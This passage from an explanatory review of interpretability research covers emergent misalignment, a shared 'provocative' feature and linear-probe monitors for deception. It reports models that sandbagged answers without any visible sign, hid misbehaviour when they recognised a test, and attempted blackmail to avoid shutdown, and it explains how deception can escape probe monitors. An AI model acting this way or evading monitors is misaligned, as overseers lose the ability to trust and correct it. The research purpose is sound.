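Many unrelated rules can therefore determine when a model refuses, even though their output is a single direction. On this account, a researcher who adds $r$ produces the same effect as hundreds of heuristics acting together. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons' output vectors steer models about as well as vectors from trained methods, which supports the comparison.

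Reuse also makes learning easier. If many later components already respond to a direction, a small change in the activations along it alters many outputs at once. Learning a separate rule for each kind of request would require many more changes. Shone and Dunlap report that fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller dataset, reuses the functions neurons already had after pretraining.

This convenience could have a bad side effect, because training on a narrow task might move a control that affects everything else. Something like this happens in emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, and it sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers in 20 percent of samples on eight selected questions and 6 percent on a broader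 set of 48. When they presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

Separately fine-tuned models seem to change in similar ways, as Soligo and colleagues reported in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) summarizes such work as finding similar directions across fine-tuned models and showing that interventions along them influence behavior. It then compares attention heads in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B. Three of the five most important heads were in the same places in all three versions, and activations from one version could partly replace those from another. However, some overlap is to be expected because all three versions started from the same model.

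### A persona that existed before the bad training

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether the shared structure exists before fine-tuning. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B on the same replies after two instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Since the replies were the same, the difference in activations should reflect how the model represented the speaker.

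Nadaf did this for four unrelated subjects and kept four directions for each. The sets for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, where 1 means the sets are identical, compared with 0.0008 for random sets. The sets therefore overlap substantially, but they don't reduce to one direction common to all four subjects.

Fine-tuning on bad advice made 27.7 percent of the model's replies misaligned. When Nadaf removed the shared directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate was zero. Removing random directions made no difference. Adding the shared directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4 percent of replies misaligned.

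Removing the directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow behavior in the training data, so the experiment can't separate what makes the learning generalize beyond that behavior from what the model needs to learn it.

Nadaf considers two explanations for the spread. Bad advice may serve as evidence during training about the kind of speaker the model is imitating, which then affects its answers on every topic. Or training may change directions that help with the narrow task and also happen to influence other behavior. Spreading a fixed number of bad examples over four subjects caused more misalignment than concentrating them in one. This fits the first explanation, because bad advice on every subject is stronger evidence about the speaker. The results on insecure code fit that explanation poorly. Nadaf's models trained on insecure code presented as educational gave misaligned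 replies 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time, slightly more than the 1.8 to 5.2 percent for those trained on plain insecure code.

### The "provocative" feature

OpenAI found an overlap between two behaviors that seem even further apart. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, studied one model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information, and another that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it shouldn't. For each model, they collected pairs of good and bad replies to the same prompts and searched for SAE features responsible for the difference. They estimated how much a feature $d_i$ contributed to a reply as

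$$\delta_i = -(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((a - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $a$ is the activation, $\bar{a}$ is its average over many prompts, and $g$ is the direction in which the reply's probability falls fastest. The score is high only if the feature makes the reply more likely and is unusually active. This excludes features that could produce the behavior but were not involved.

The same feature came first in both searches. Of the features tested, it also steered a normal model most strongly toward either behavior, increasing misalignment by 53 percent and undesirable validation by 40 percent. It makes words such as "outrage", "unacceptable" and "screaming" more likely and activates on heated political writing, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature.

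One feature influences both behaviors, which fits the idea of shared controls but doesn't make them one behavior. Many other features also steered the models toward or away from each behavior. The steered text used aggressive and often violent rhetoric, so the feature may partly push the models toward extreme language, which a grader could count as misaligned on one set of prompts and as excessive validation on the other. Testing the feature the way Shih and colleagues tested the hidden bit would require a clearer prediction of what the feature should do in each context.

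### Why good behavior spreads less easily

Good training often doesn't spread as widely as bad training does, though it should if models have broad controls for character. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

The difference may come from what the examples imply about the speaker. A reckless answer about medicine is unusual for an assistant and suggests a reckless speaker. The model would already predict a sensible answer from almost any assistant, so training on one creates little pressure for a general change. A few local rules may be enough to reproduce the desired replies, in which case the model learns those rules instead.

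Other results from Anthropic fit this explanation. Training Claude on demonstrations of good behavior was often insufficient, but training it on documents about its constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably improved its behavior in situations very unlike the training material. Teaching it to explain why some actions are better than others also helped. Such training describes a character directly, so it may be more likely to change whatever represents character in the model. Nobody has yet reported whether only the successful methods move a shared direction.

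So training can move a shared control, but whether it does seems to depend on the data. The data may also explain why the eight cases differ. Developers train models to refuse many kinds of request in much the same words, so a common direction for refusal can be useful. Training on ordinary text doesn't reward a model for having one direction that makes all its sums right or wrong.

### What this means for detecting deception

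Shared directions would help catch models that deceive people. The simplest monitor is a linear probe that raises an alarm when its reading passes some threshold. *Monitoring concepts*, part of an online review of AI safety research, describes the aim of work in this area as flagging some of the hidden misalignment in deployed systems at low cost, and lists *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* as an example.

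Such monitors matter more as a model's written reasoning reveals less. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

But a monitor on a direction covers only deception that involves that direction. If $s$ is the share of deceptive replies that do, $c$ the share of those that the monitor catches, and $f$ the rate at which it flags everything else, then

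$$\text{share of deception caught} = s\,c + (1 - s)\,f$$

With invented values of $s = 0.6$, $c = 0.95$ and $f = 0.01$, the monitor catches about 57 percent of deception. Researchers who tested it only on the kind of deception they had used to build it would measure a catch rate of 95 percent.

The experiment with harmful framing shows how deception, or something close to it, could bypass a monitor. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly, and its replies showed no sign of this. A refusal feature was responsible, so a probe trained on examples of lying might not detect this behavior. A monitor on the refusal feature could have caught it, but only if someone had thought to check for refusal in replies that contained no explicit refusal.

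Choosing a feature by its apparent meaning is risky too. The *Circuits Updates* from 2026 describe several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. Researchers tested them in a fictional scenario where an assistant is about to be shut down and could prevent it by blackmailing someone. The model normally refuses and recognizes the test. Steering with one of the features made it attempt blackmail, but steering with the others didn't. Only the effective feature connected to later features about acting on desperation, while the others connected to features about discussing it. A monitor that used one of the other features would flag novels and news reports, and might miss cases where the model acted on desperation.

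A monitor can detect deception from a by-product that doesn't cause it, as long as the by-product is present whenever the model deceives. The studies of invented entities and of sycophancy found signals that predict a behavior almost perfectly but don't control it. Such a signal can stop predicting the behavior when the context changes or after further training, and researchers who don't know what links the two will have little warning.

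Testing the coverage is difficult because models may behave well when they recognize a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests. After researchers subtracted a vector for awareness of being evaluated, the rate of misalignment rose to about 8 percent. A monitor used only on the original test runs would have had no misbehavior to detect, so the lack of alerts would not have shown whether it could detect any.

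If deception arises partly from scattered rules, monitors will have to watch more than one direction. Individual neurons are one option. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons they selected without labeled examples generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers. Developers could combine such detectors with a probe, then test the combination on kinds of deception they excluded when building it.
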